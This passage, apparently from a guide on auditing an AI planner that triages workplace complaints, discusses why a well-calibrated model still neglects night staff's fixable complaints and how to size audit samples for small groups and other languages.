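| Night staff | 50 | 150 | 60 | 30 (50%) |

The planner is perfectly calibrated for both groups, yet it dismisses half of the night staff's fixable complaints and a tenth of the day staff's. Raising all the night staff's probabilities would reduce the neglect, but it would also spoil the calibration and make the planner pursue many complaints it can't fix. Finding out what distinguishes the 30 fixable complaints from the 120 unfixable ones that also got a probability of 20% would be better. The planner may have less information about night work because nobody has recorded when those workers sleep or how they get home.

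The comparison should cover language and disability as well as shifts. Anthropic notes that most of its audits are in English, so its results underrepresent problems that arise more readily in other languages. The planner's testers could translate the same complaints with known answers and check whether the probabilities change.

Small groups need a higher sampling rate. If night staff account for 60 of the 800 complaints dismissed each week, a 5% sample contains only 39 of theirs after thirteen weeks, and an estimate of 20% would have a margin of about 13 points either way. Sampling a quarter of their complaints would yield 195 and reduce the margin to less than six points. Sampling complaints misses workers who have stopped complaining because nobody answered, so the developer should also check a random sample of the night staff's calendars.
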